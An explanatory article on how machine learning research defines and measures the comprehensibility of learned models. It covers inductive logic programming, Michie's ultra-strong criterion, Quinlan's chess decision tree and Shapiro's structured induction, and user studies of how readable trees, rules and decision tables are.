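# How machine learning research defines and tests comprehensible models

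## Learned models and how a logic program is read

In machine learning, comprehensibility is the degree to which people can understand what a computer has learned from data. Researchers have proposed several criteria for it since the 1980s. Some depend only on the length or form of the learned model, some require that a person can work out its output for a given input, and the most demanding requires that people who read it become better at the task themselves. Much of the testing with human readers has come from inductive logic programming (ILP), a branch of machine learning that produces if-then rules that a computer can run and a person can read.

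A learning program produces a model. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) define a model as a fixed function that turns an input into a prediction, with parameters set by earlier measurements. By this definition, Newton's law of gravitation and a neural network are both models and differ mainly in size. Researchers who work with logic tend to call a model a "hypothesis" or "theory".

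A model that had memorised its examples would score perfectly on them and be useless for anything else. Researchers therefore divide their examples at random, train the model on one part and measure its accuracy on the other. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points to a weakness in this procedure: both parts come from the same source. One model of the risk of dying from pneumonia rated patients as safer if they also had asthma. The pattern was real, because these patients had received more aggressive treatment, and it would also have appeared in held-back records from the same source. But if a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, asthmatic patients would have received less care and the pattern would no longer have held. A doctor who could read the model might have noticed the asthma rule, which the accuracy figure could not reveal.

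Equally accurate models can also differ greatly in how much a reader can understand from them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) compares two ways of predicting whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, takes more than 130 factors as input. The alternative is a list of three rules that the learning algorithm CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everybody else. The two have similar rates of true and false positives on the Florida data. A judge can see from the list that it leaves out the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS leaves it out too,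 but Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. COMPAS also requires many more entries, which leaves more room for typing errors. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all COMPAS surveys will contain an error.

The comparison is imperfect because COMPAS is opaque due to secrecy rather than complexity. Experts designed it by hand, and according to Rudin, its documentation suggests that people could read the model if the company published it.

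In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" for the fact that many datasets admit many different models with about the same error. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that where the effect is large, some of the good models are likely to be simple. When data are noisy, meaning that the inputs do not fully determine the outcome, complex models do worse on new data. This pushes the analyst towards a simpler class of models, and a larger share of that class performs about equally well. Simple functions can also approximate complicated ones, so a large set of good complicated models will usually have a simple one among them or close by. This argument applies less to problems without noise, such as recognizing a chair in a photograph, where the image fully determines the answer. Enormous neural networks dominate on images and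 language.

### Readable models and post-hoc explanations

The usual remedy for a model that nobody can read is a post-hoc explanation, produced after training. The explanation is often a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin objects that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the original everywhere could replace it. If the explanation matches 90% of the time, the user does not know which 10% of cases to distrust. Even a close match proves little about how the original works. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a model that uses race can closely match scores calculated without it.

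*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that neural networks that perform equally well can differ in their internal mechanisms. A perfectly faithful explanation of one network therefore describes only one of many possible networks, and another training run might have produced one that works quite differently.

Lipton is more tolerant of post-hoc explanations. A diagnostic model that points to similar past cases may inform a doctor without revealing how it works, and people also explain their decisions without describing how their brains work. Lipton also denies that rules and decision trees are inherently readable, because a long list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Both points seem right, but someone who offers a post-hoc explanation has to show that it matches the model and that it helps the person, while someone who offers a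 readable model only has to show that it helps.

Researchers use "interpretable" and "explainable" in different ways, which makes this subject harder to discuss. Rudin says an interpretable model is usually one whose designer has constrained its form so that it is useful to someone or respects what is known about the domain, though no all-purpose definition is possible. "Explainable" machine learning, in Rudin's usage, means attaching a second model to a black box, which Rudin considers a poor substitute for an interpretable model. For Gambhir and colleagues, interpretability concerns how a model reaches its output. Explainability concerns whether a scientist can connect that process to existing knowledge of the subject, which generally requires some interpretability first.

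Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) distinguish four terms in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*. A transparent model is one that people can understand on its own. Interpretability is the clarity of the information a system reveals, explainability is the system's role as an interface that explains, and comprehensibility is the system's ability to represent what it has learned in a form people can understand. Lipton had already concluded that interpretability is "not a monolithic concept".

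### Reading a logic program

ILP sidesteps part of this trouble, since the model is itself a text. A logic program consists of facts and rules. The following one, apart from the names of two relations and some of the variables, comes from Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*:

```
grandparent(X,Y) :- parent(X,Z), parent(Z,Y).
parent(V,W) :- father(V,W).
parent(V,W) :- mother(V,W).
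father(john,mary).
mother(mary,harry).
```

The last two lines are facts, which state that John is the father of Mary and that Mary is the mother of Harry. The words in front of the brackets, such as `father`, are predicates, which name a property or a relation. Capital letters are variables that can stand for anyone. The sign `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". The first line therefore means that X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of some Z and Z is a parent of Y. The next two lines give two ways of being a parent, either of which is enough.

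To check whether `grandparent(john,harry)` is true, we start with the first rule, the only one with `grandparent` on its left, and substitute John for X and Harry for Y. We then need some Z such that John is a parent of Z and Z is a parent of Harry. By the second line, John is a parent of anyone he is the father of, and he is Mary's father, so we try Mary as Z. Next we check whether Mary is a parent of Harry. The father rule fails because no fact makes Mary anyone's father, but the mother rule succeeds because the last line makes her Harry's mother. Therefore `grandparent(john,harry)` is true.

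If the question were `grandparent(mary,harry)`, the search would fail, because Mary's only child in the program is Harry, and Harry is not his own parent. ILP usually treats whatever a program cannot derive as false, so the answer is no. Logicians call this convention the closed world assumption.

Muggleton and colleagues wrote `p` where the program above has `grandparent`, and `p1` where it has `parent`. The computer gives the same answers either way, but a human reader may well find the two versions very different.

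### The problem that ILP solves

In the example a person wrote the rules. An ILP system has to find them. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, state the standard form of the task. The system receives background knowledge B, which is a logic program of facts and rules that it may use, together with a set of positive examples E⁺ and a set of negative examples E⁻. It must return a hypothesis H, another logic program, such that

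- B and H together entail every example in E⁺ (H is then *complete*), and
- B and H together entail no example in E⁻ (H is then *consistent*).

To entail an example is to make it follow logically, as `grandparent(john,harry)` followed above.

Cropper and Dumančić illustrate this with four people. Alice and Bob build Lego for a living, Claire and Dave are estate agents, and only Alice and Claire enjoy Lego. Alice is happy and the other three are not. The rule that Lego builders are happy fails, because it also makes Bob happy. The rule that estate agents are happy leaves Alice out. Among the candidates only this one passes both conditions:

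```
happy(A) :- lego_builder(A), enjoys_lego(A).
```

The two conditions concern only the training examples. The fact `happy(alice)` would also satisfy them, but it predicts nothing about a fifth person. ILP systems exclude such answers by restricting the form of rules, and a learned rule must still be tested on unseen cases, like any other model. Real examples also contain mistakes, so there may be no sensible program that meets both conditions. Many systems then look for a good score instead. Aleph, one of the most popular, by default scores a rule by the number of positive examples it covers minus the number of negative ones.

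### Meta-rules, Metagol and invented predicates

One way to restrict the form of rules is to supply templates. A meta-rule is a rule with blanks where the predicates should be. The *chain* meta-rule, for instance, is

```
P(A,B) :- Q(A,C), R(C,B).
```

where P, Q and R stand for predicates that the learner has to fill in. With `grandparent` for P and `parent` for both Q and R, it becomes the grandparent rule.

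Metagol, an ILP system whose basic version takes fewer than 100 lines of code, learns by trying to prove the positive examples. Cropper and Dumančić follow it through a family tree in which the background knowledge contains only mothers and fathers. Take the example that Ann is a grandparent of Amelia. Metagol first looks for a proof in what it already has, and finds none. It then tries a template that simply equates one relation with another, which would require some known relation between Ann and Amelia, and this fails too. Next comes the chain template, which requires a person C whom some relation links to Ann and some relation links to Amelia. Ann is the mother of Amy and Amy is the mother of Amelia, so the proof goes through, and Metagol keeps the rule that it used:

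```
grandparent(A,B) :- mother(A,C), mother(C,B).
```

The remaining positive examples run through a father and then a mother, through two fathers, and through a mother and then a father. Each would need its own rule. Once Metagol has proved all the positive examples, it checks the program against the negative ones. If it finds a conflict, it goes back and tries other proofs.

Continuing in this way would give four rules. Metagol, however, searches for short programs first, allowing one rule, then two, then three, and with each additional rule it may introduce one additional predicate that appears nowhere in its input. At three rules it finds a program that begins:

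```
grandparent(A,B) :- grandparent_1(A,C), grandparent_1(C,B).
```

The other two rules define the new predicate, `grandparent_1`, which holds between a father and his child and between a mother and hers. It is therefore the relation *parent*, which nobody had supplied. ILP researchers call this step predicate invention. It shortens the program from four rules to three, and from twelve occurrences of predicates to seven.

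In other cases the learner could not succeed without inventing a predicate. Suppose Metagol has only the chain template and two operations on lists, one that takes the first element and one that removes it. A program that returns the third letter of a word needs three steps, but the chain template allows only two. So Metagol invents a predicate that removes the first two letters, and chains it with the operation that takes the first element.

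The two grandparent programs give the same answer to every question about grandparents, which is a closer match than an equal error rate, but their texts differ. The shorter program may not be easier for people to understand, because they have to work out that the name `grandparent_1` stands for *parent*. Muggleton and colleagues have tested on students how much such invented predicates help.

Metagol has limits that affect how widely results obtained with it apply. The user must choose the templates, and choosing too few may exclude the right program, while choosing too many makes the search unmanageable. The basic system also cannot handle mislabelled examples. Rudin's reason for expecting simple models to exist depended on noise, so it does not apply to the clean problems on which Metagol does best.

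### Why a claim of understanding needs a comparison group

Cropper and Dumančić write that people can easily read logic programs because logic resembles natural language. This is plausible for the grandparent rule but much less so for a program of forty rules with invented names. Inspecting the program cannot settle the claim, because it is about people. According to Ai and colleagues, much research on explanation has nonetheless relied on subjective views of what people will understand, often without measuring the effect on the intended users.

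Muggleton and colleagues propose a test of how comprehensible a program is. Participants study the program briefly and then classify new cases without being able to see it. Their average accuracy is the program's comprehensibility for that group. This is in effect the same measure that researchers use for models, accuracy on unseen cases.

A high score does not by itself show that the rule helped. Anyone who knows what a grandparent is can answer questions about a family tree without reading a rule, and in a less familiar subject people might have worked out the concept from the examples. An experimenter also has to know how well similar people do without the rule. Muggleton and colleagues therefore distinguish comprehension after studying the training examples alone from comprehension after studying the program that a machine learned from those examples. The comparison follows Donald Michie,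 a pioneer of machine learning, who demanded in 1988 that the machine teach people something that raises their performance above what they would achieve by studying the data.

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, quantify the comparison as the explanatory effect, which is the average accuracy of people who receive an explanation drawn from the learned rules, minus the average accuracy of people who learn by themselves. The effect can be negative. In their trials with simple games, some learned rules left readers performing significantly worse than people who had never seen them. The experimenters could not have detected this without the second group.

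## The chess decision tree experts could not read, and Michie's three criteria

Michie's demand that a machine should teach people grew out of work on expert systems, which are programs that give specialist advice and can explain it on request. Developers usually built them by interviewing a specialist and turning the answers into rules. Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, reports that this method stopped working surprisingly early as tasks became more complex, because specialists could not put much of their skill into words. But they could train apprentices, and did so mostly with carefully ordered examples. Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh therefore gave the examples to a learning program, which produced the rules.

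In the 1970s Ryszard Michalski's group at the University of Illinois used a program to learn rules for diagnosing soybean diseases from 307 cases. The plant pathologist Barry Jacobsen also wrote rules for the same diseases, which diagnosed 83% of 376 new cases correctly, and 93% after Jacobsen improved them. The learned rules diagnosed all but one of the 376 correctly. Jacobsen could read the learned rules, and adopted them as reference material in place of the ones Jacobsen had written.

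### A correct tree that a chess master could not follow

In 1978 Michie set a class at Stanford University a hard programming exercise from chess, and Ross Quinlan, a visiting professor, decided to try it. The learning program that came out of this, ID3, produces decision trees, which sort cases by asking a series of questions. Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, a doctoral thesis from Edinburgh, gives a small example about when to use an umbrella:

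```
weather
  blustery: don't use
  dry:      don't use
  wet:      sheltered
              yes: don't use
              no:  soaked
                     yes: don't use
                     no:  use
```

ID3 starts from examples that each list the values of some attributes (here the weather, being sheltered and being soaked) and the right answer. It chooses one attribute, divides the examples by its values, and does the same within each group until all the examples in a group have the same answer. If there are very many examples, it grows a tree from a small sample and looks for cases outside the sample that the tree gets wrong. It adds some of these to the sample, throws the tree away and grows a new one. A hard problem can take about twenty rounds.

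Quinlan applied ID3 to the endgame of king and rook against king and knight. The task was to decide whether the side with the knight is lost in three ply (a ply is one move by one player), meaning that the side with the rook has a move after which, whatever the reply, it can capture the knight or give checkmate. Chess masters can take half a minute over such a position and occasionally get it wrong. Quinlan worked out 49 attributes, and ID3 built its tree from 715 examples in 34 seconds. The tree had 177 nodes, counting both questions and answers (the umbrella tree has eight). Quinlan spent months writing the best conventional program he could for the same task, and the tree ran five times faster.

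But a chess master who looked at the tree could not make sense of even parts of it, which Michie called "a total blackout". The Edinburgh laboratory repeatedly had the same experience with other chess material, as did its industrial partners with process control and with finding faults in circuit boards. Michie accepted that an unreadable program is good enough for some purposes, but not for running a nuclear power station or a missile warning system.

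Shapiro describes a milder case from a steel mill that involved no learning program. In 1975 productivity at the Hoogovens strip mill dropped below that of mills with traditional controls after the company installed a highly automated control system. The operators did not fully understand the theory behind its programs, so they left the system alone until something was clearly going wrong, and then intervened too late.

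Michie concluded that the chess tree was not a concept in the human sense. Gaines quotes Quinlan's summary of this view in *Structured and Unstructured Induction with EDAGs*. Michie used "concept expression" to mean a description that is correct, that a computer can run, and that a person can take in and use. ID3's tree was correct and ran quickly, but nobody could use it without a machine. Quinlan agreed that such a structure does not count as knowledge. On this definition, whether something is a concept depends partly on who has to use it. Michie later called a similar tree "an end-game theory for Martians", which suggests that a mind with a different memory might have no trouble using it.

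### The human window

A tree of 177 nodes fits on a few sheets of paper, so its length alone does not obviously explain why experts could not read it. To address this, Michie considered how much memory a problem-solving method takes to store and how much computation it takes to run.

King and pawn against king, an elementary endgame that Shapiro also studied, illustrates the trade-off between memory and calculation. With Black to move, there are 83,622 legal positions. A table listing the result of each would make calculation unnecessary, but nobody could memorise it. Storing only the rules of chess and searching ahead from each position would take very little memory, but the longest wins take 38 ply, and nobody can search all the variations to that depth in their head. People can use only methods between these extremes, which require a moderate amount of both memory and calculation. Michie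 called this range the "human window". In *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, Van Emden and Vellino analyse such trade-offs in chess endgames and suggest that the window gives a hint of what a machine's representations would have to be like to be equivalent to human thought.

Shapiro found that a few rare exceptions can account for much of a tree's size. One part of the king-and-pawn solution is a 17-node tree that decides whether the pawn can reach the far end of the board without help from its king. Removing two attributes that deal with rare cases reduces the tree to 13 nodes, and it still classifies 99.998% of positions correctly. A person might reasonably prefer the smaller tree and handle the exceptions another way.

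A short method can still be unreadable. In 1977 Don Beal wrote a program for this same endgame as a table of only 48 rules. It was correct and exceptionally fast, but according to Shapiro it was completely opaque to anyone who inspected it. The human window is therefore better understood as a limit on what people could use, since they may not understand a method that falls inside it. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues returned to the idea in 2020 with their "cognitive window", which concerns when a learned rule helps its reader.

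### Shapiro's named sub-concepts

Shapiro set out to make ID3 produce "brain-compatible" trees, meaning trees that a person can understand and apply mentally to any case. The main test was an endgame in which White has a king and a pawn and Black has a king and a rook. The pawn is on a7, one step from becoming a queen, and it is White's turn. White can force a win in 129,825 of the 209,718 legal positions. None of the chess books Shapiro consulted covered this endgame, and the masters Shapiro asked thought nobody could write a complete set of rules for it.

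In Shapiro's method, structured induction, a chess player first says which features of a position matter for the verdict. If a programmer can code a feature in about a screenful of text, it becomes a basic attribute. If not, it becomes a smaller problem, which the player breaks down in the same way. No problem may have more than seven attributes. ID3 then learns a tree for each problem from the player's examples, starting with the smallest problems. The player reads each tree and adds examples where it goes wrong. Once the player is satisfied, the tree receives a name and serves as a single attribute one level up.

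Michie, in *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills*, gives the top level of the result in English. White wins if White can safely capture the black rook. White also wins if all of the following are false:

- a black piece controls the square on which the pawn would become a queen;
- the white king is in stalemate;
- Black has a good threat of a delayed skewer;
- Black has a simple way of delaying the pawn's promotion.

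A skewer is an attack on a piece that has to move away, exposing another piece behind it. The delayed-skewer and simple-delay conditions are themselves learned trees. The simple-delay tree tests, for example, whether the white king is in check, and another learned tree determines whether that check delays White for long enough. A chess player can follow the top level without reading these trees, and can look up one condition without reading the others.

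The full solution had nine trees on four levels, with 108 nodes (Gaines counts 122). For comparison, Shapiro gave ID3 the same basic attributes without the intermediate concepts and used it to grow 50 completely correct single trees. These averaged 95.6 nodes and took 15.5% less computation to run on average, so the version that chess players could read was larger and slower.

It also took about ten person-weeks of work, including the programming and the chess players' time but not the development of the software tools. Shapiro and two students at Illinois, none of them strong players, spent about four person-weeks on the first version. The other six went into improving it with examples from Danny Kopec, a US national master and former Scottish champion.

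| Stage | Examples so far | Positions misclassified, out of 209,718 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 1,918 |
| 2 | 181 | 227 |
| 3 | 261 | 69 |
| 4 | 364 | 15 |

The solution was about 99.1% correct after the first four weeks, and the next six weeks dealt with less than 1% of the positions. Shapiro found the last 15 errors only after computing the correct result for every position. The system could print each question it asked and the answer, so Shapiro could easily see which attribute was wrong and corrected all 15 errors in under two hours. Equally subtle errors had previously taken about twenty times as long to correct.

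The chess players also contributed much of the knowledge in the solution, and Shapiro estimated how much. Suppose someone has to guess whether a random position is a win and knows only that 61.9% of positions are. Information theory measures this person's uncertainty in bits:

−(0.619 × log₂ 0.619 + 0.381 × log₂ 0.381) = 0.959

A perfectly correct rule removes all of this uncertainty. With the hierarchy, ID3 reproduced the perfect solution from 61 examples. When Shapiro gave ID3 the same examples without the hierarchy, its trees classified only 72% of positions correctly on average and removed 0.151 bits of the uncertainty. Shapiro attributed the remaining 0.808 bits, or 84%, to the players' division of the problem. This figure may be somewhat too high, because without the hierarchy ID3 had to choose among all 36 attributes at once, and the algorithm may have caused part of the failure.

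Dividing a problem into parts does not guarantee that the parts will be readable. Shapiro also used the method on king and pawn against king, where a complete table of results was available from the start. Whenever a tree misclassified a position, the team could change the definition of an attribute to fix that case. The trees stayed simple, but the attributes became cumbersome and hard to understand. The pawn-and-rook endgame had no such table until late in the project, so the chess player had to judge what was wrong with an attribute. Each attribute therefore had to remain understandable to a chess player.

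### How well did people understand the result?

The evidence is encouraging but informal. Kopec read three versions of the automatic explanation for one position and preferred the shortest. According to Michie, endgame specialists who questioned the system felt that it had a better grasp of this small area than they did at every level. Shapiro knew nothing about the endgame when he began the project, and by its later stages he could discuss the endgame's complexities with Kopec on equal terms. But he had spent weeks building the system, and might have learned as much by studying the positions for as long. The thesis concludes that the rules, written out in English, could be useful for teaching, but this is a prediction about readers.

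Gaines was less impressed, and found the nine trees fairly difficult to understand separately and incomprehensible in combination. Gaines preferred to state a general verdict first and then list the exceptions, some of which have exceptions of their own. A program called Induct learned a description of this kind for Shapiro's endgame without anyone dividing the problem up, and Gaines considered the result about as simple as the structured solution. But Induct used the attributes that came from Shapiro's work with chess players, and Shapiro doubted that anyone could have found an adequate set without first dividing the problem up. Gaines judged the description by its compactness and its resemblance to the experts' version, and did not test whether people could use it.

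### From Michalski's postulate to Michie's criteria

In 1983 Michalski, whose group had done the soybean work, proposed a general standard called the comprehensibility postulate. Under this postulate, the results of computer induction should be symbolic descriptions similar in meaning and structure to those a human expert might produce after observing the same things. Each component should be understandable as a single "chunk" of information and directly interpretable in natural language. The descriptions should also integrate quantitative and qualitative concepts.

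The postulate explains fairly well what was wrong with Quinlan's tree. The tree was symbolic, and a reader could put each of its questions into words, but no chess player would have described the endgame that way. Shapiro's hierarchy resembles an expert's description because experts laid it out. The postulate is less helpful where no expert description exists. A program might discover something no expert would have thought of and still be able to explain it.

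In *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) set out to develop software that could tutor human experts in subjects too complex for anyone to master unaided. They first considered the endgame of king and two bishops against king and knight, but A. J. Roycroft, whom they considered the world's foremost endgame scholar, studied it and showed partial mastery when tested. They therefore moved on to king and two bishops against king and queen, which has about a hundred million positions. They sent thirteen grandmasters one of the longest winning lines and asked them to divide it into phases of play. Only three replied, and all three asked that their comments not be made public. A standard based on what experts would say is of little use for a problem like this, but researchers can still test whether people play better after the machine has taught them.

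In the same year Michie proposed three criteria for machine learning. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues state them as follows in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*:

- The *weak* criterion: the learner's predictions improve as it receives more data.
- The *strong* criterion: in addition, the learner provides its hypotheses in symbolic form.
- The *ultra-strong* criterion: in addition, the learner teaches the hypothesis to a person, whose performance then rises above that of a person who studies the training data alone.

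A neural network that becomes more accurate with more data meets Michie's weak criterion but not his strong one, because its millions of numerical weights are not a symbolic hypothesis in the sense he meant. Quinlan's tree seems to meet the strong criterion, since it consists entirely of named attributes and their values, but a chess master could not follow it. Symbolic form is therefore not enough for people to understand a model, which is a good reason to have the ultra-strong criterion too.

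### What the ultra-strong criterion requires

The ultra-strong criterion includes the strong one, so the hypothesis must be symbolic. This seems stricter than necessary. The purpose of the additional requirement is that people improve, and they might improve because a machine shows them well-chosen examples or demonstrates good moves. Michie had pointed out that human experts teach largely in this way, because they cannot state their own rules. A machine that taught in the same way, and as well as these experts do, would fail the criterion. It would be reasonable to drop the symbolic requirement if the aim is to find out whether machines can pass on what they have learned, though there is more reason to keep it if people should be able to inspect and correct what the machine has learned.

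The pupil is compared only with people who have studied the same data, so the pupil does not have to match the machine, or outperform an expert or someone who has read a good textbook.

The difficulty of meeting the criterion depends on how much people can learn from the data, which varies enormously. Michie discusses a problem in which the learner must recognise illegal chess positions with only a white king, a white rook and a black king on the board. A position is illegal if, for instance, the rook is attacking the black king when it is White's turn to move. Each example consists of six numbers giving the squares of the three pieces, followed by "yes" if the position is illegal or "no" if it is legal. The line `7 6 3 7 3 8 yes` describes an illegal position because the rook and the black king both stand on the third file with nothing between them.

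People who looked at such lines for several hours found no meaningful pattern. Jane Mitchell, a professional data analyst free to use any statistical tools, found a complete and correct rule in two days. A lesson that taught half of the rule would therefore have greatly improved on the untrained group's result but fallen well short of the analyst's. The way the data were presented must also have mattered, since a chess player who saw the same positions on a board would probably have noticed the rook's attacks very quickly. So a claim that a system meets the ultra-strong criterion is incomplete without a description of who studied the data, in what form and for how long.

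The learning programs in this comparison also show that a more accurate model can be harder to read. Decision trees grown from 700 examples using only the six numbers did no better than always answering "legal", which is correct 67% of the time. When Michie and Michael Bain added the 15 differences between pairs of the numbers, the same method reached about 98%, but the trees had 40 to 50 nodes and were hard to read. An early ILP system, CIGOL, learned from only 100 examples at a time, and the best of its five results was 91% correct. Its rules were incomplete, but they were short and clear. CIGOL's rules could still rank higher under the ultra-strong criterion, because a reader who remembers most of a correct rule may do better than one who gets nothing from a tree, but nobody tested this on readers.

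A model that people understand perfectly can also fail the criterion. The umbrella tree is easy to follow, but most people would already know its rule or work it out from a handful of examples. People taught by the machine would then do no better than those who had only seen the data, because they didn't need the lesson. The criterion is most informative when people can understand the rule but can't work it out from the data themselves. In the first experimental test, Muggleton and colleagues used a made-up chemistry whose rules nobody could have known in advance.

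### Mitchell's definition

The definition of learning that became standard is much closer to the weak criterion. In the 1997 textbook *Machine Learning*, Tom Mitchell wrote that a program learns from experience E, with respect to a class of tasks T and a performance measure P, if its performance on those tasks, as measured by P, improves with E. In Quinlan's problem, T would be classifying positions with a rook against a knight, E would be the examples, and P would be the share of positions classified correctly. By this definition, ID3 has learned if more examples give a more accurate tree, even if no chess player can follow it.

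Muggleton and colleagues say the change happened because researchers could easily measure predictive accuracy but had no comparable way to measure comprehensibility. They add that the focus on accuracy ultimately favoured statistical methods over symbolic ones. Mitchell's wording does not strictly exclude Michie's concern, because if a program's task is to teach people to judge an endgame, P can be the score that its pupils achieve. But for most tasks researchers took P to be the program's own accuracy, which they could calculate from held-back examples without recruiting readers.

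## Judging a model by its size and form

Researchers can also judge how comprehensible a model is without recruiting readers, usually by measuring its size. For a decision tree, this might be the number of leaves (the end points that give an answer), for a set of rules the number of conditions, and for a neural network the number of connections. *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) cites many studies that use such counts, on the assumption that a less complex model is easier to understand. These counts are proxy measures, because researchers calculate them from the model alone and use them in place of a direct measure of human understanding.

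For linear models, the usual proxy is sparsity. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. It is sparse if most of the weights are zero, which lets the reader ignore most of the inputs. Gambhir and colleagues compare interpretability to a model's description length, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that computes it. They think the values of the parameters mostly don't affect interpretability, since Newton's law of gravitation would be just as interpretable if the gravitational constant were 1 instead of 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹. But they make an exception for special values such as zero, which can simplify the model's form, and the use of sparsity as a proxy depends on this exception.

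An even simpler criterion is the model's family. Researchers commonly regard trees and rules as comprehensible and neural networks as black boxes, without examining the particular model.

Researchers still use these criteria. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared nine interpretable methods for predicting numbers and seven for sorting cases into two classes, using 216 real datasets. They accept that many aspects of interpretability depend on human judgement, but to keep a comparison of more than 700,000 training runs consistent, they used "structural proxies" such as sparsity and tree size. They found no objective way to compare the interpretability of a tree with that of a linear model, so they ranked the methods mainly by predictive performance. One of the methods, k-nearest neighbours, classifies a new case by looking up the most similar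 stored cases. It counts as interpretable because this procedure is simple, but the model consists of the entire training set, so it would score very badly if judged by its number of parts.

### The same classifier in different formats

A model's size depends partly on how someone writes it down. Shapiro's umbrella tree has eight nodes. The same classifier fits into a decision table with five rows:

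| Weather | Sheltered | Soaked | Umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|
| blustery | any | any | don't use |
| dry | any | any | don't use |
| wet | yes | any | don't use |
| wet | no | yes | don't use |
| wet | no | no | use |

The function can also be written as one rule with three conditions: use the umbrella if the weather is wet and you are neither sheltered nor soaked, and otherwise don't. All three versions always give the same answer, so eight nodes, five rows and three conditions are all measures of the same function. These counts don't show which version people would find easiest to use.

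Analysts use decision tables for problems such as assessing credit risk, which Mues, Huysmans and colleagues (2004) studied in *Comprehensible Credit-Scoring Knowledge Visualization Using Decision Tables and Diagrams*. Several of the same researchers later compared formats in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011). They gave classifiers in these formats to business students who had never used any of them. The students had to classify a case, check whether a classifier agreed with a statement, and decide whether two classifiers were equivalent. The researchers recorded whether each answer was correct, how long it took and how confident the student was. Piltaver and colleagues report that the results favoured "single-hit" decision tables, in which every case matches exactly one row.

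Layout may explain part of this advantage. The crowdsourced experiment in *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) varied whether conditions on the same feature lined up across rules, and whether conditions appeared as symbols or graphics. Both alignment and graphics made people faster without making them less accurate, but alignment had a much stronger effect. Decision tables align features automatically, unlike rules listed in ordinary text. The aligned and unaligned versions of a rule set contain the same conditions, so counting conditions can't distinguish them.

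Also in 2011, Allahyari and Lavesson showed 50 students pairs of models produced by three tree-learning and three rule-learning programs, and asked which model in each pair was easier to understand. The students tended to choose trees over rules and simpler models over more complex ones. This supports using size only as a proxy for how easy a model looks to understand, since students may still misread a model they find easy. Huysmans and colleagues' tasks could detect such misreadings because their questions had right answers.

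How rules depend on each other also matters. In a decision list, the reader goes through the rules in order and stops at the first one that applies. In a decision set, each rule applies independently of the others. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) cites a 2016 argument by Lakkaraju and colleagues that sets are more interpretable because a reader can split them into separate patterns.

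In the list "penguins don't fly; otherwise, birds fly", the second rule is false on its own. A reader of the tenth rule in a longer list must remember that the first nine did not apply. A decision set would have to say "birds that are not penguins fly", which adds a condition. So a decision set is easier to read in pieces but can have more conditions. This difference disappears if all the rules make the same prediction. For example, all three rules in the CORELS list for predicting arrests predict an arrest, so a judge can read them in any order.

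### How much of the tree a reader needs

People rarely need a whole model to answer a question about it. On a dry day, a reader of the umbrella tree needs only its first question. Piltaver and colleagues tested how much this affects the effort of reading a tree. They recruited 69 data-mining experts, students and other computing specialists, and wrote 98 questions about trees with 3 to 11 leaves. The trees sorted animals into familiar classes such as mammals, birds and insects, so nobody needed specialist knowledge. Fifty-two people answered every question, and the other 17 did only the first task, classifying an animal.

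The researchers separately varied the number of leaves, the number of branches at each node, and "question depth", which is how far down the tree the reader has to go to find the answer. Question depth mattered most. In the classification task, greater depth made people significantly slower in 13 of 18 comparisons, and they rated the questions as harder in 16 of 18. It did not affect their accuracy, which was already 97.6%. More leaves also slowed people down, but only when the question was not trivially shallow.

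This suggests that counting leaves measures the wrong thing, or at least measures the right thing badly. Two trees can have the same number of leaves and require very different amounts of work, depending on where the common cases end up. Piltaver and colleagues therefore proposed a weighted sum of the depths of the leaves. Suppose we weight each leaf of the umbrella tree by how often people reach it. If 80% of days are dry or blustery, people need one question on those days. If they are sheltered on half of the wet days, they need two questions on 10% of days and three on the remaining 10%. The average is

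0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 questions.

In a place where it always rains, the average would be 2.5 questions for exactly the same tree.

The results also differed between groups of readers. The hardest task was to use a tree to find an unusual property of a class, such as being unable to fly for a bird. The experts answered 89% of these questions correctly and the students 64%. Piltaver and colleagues conclude that surveys with only students may give biased results, which is a problem for both of the 2011 studies. The difference between the groups is also a problem for any measure based only on the model, since both groups read the same trees.

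None of this shows how large a tree can become before people stop understanding it. Piltaver and colleagues kept their trees small so the text in them would be legible. They did not consider this a drawback, because people rarely use large trees in practice. Quinlan's chess tree, with 177 nodes, was far larger than any they tested.

### Do people prefer shorter rules?

In 2000, Michael Pazzani complained that no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible, or that size is the only thing that matters. Alex Freitas made a broader case in a 2014 review, which compared several types of classifier and described several drawbacks of using size as the only measure. One danger is that a learning program that aims for small models will oversimplify. In the extreme case, the model always predicts the most common class. Everyone can understand such a model because it has no conditions,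 but it gives no information about the individual case.

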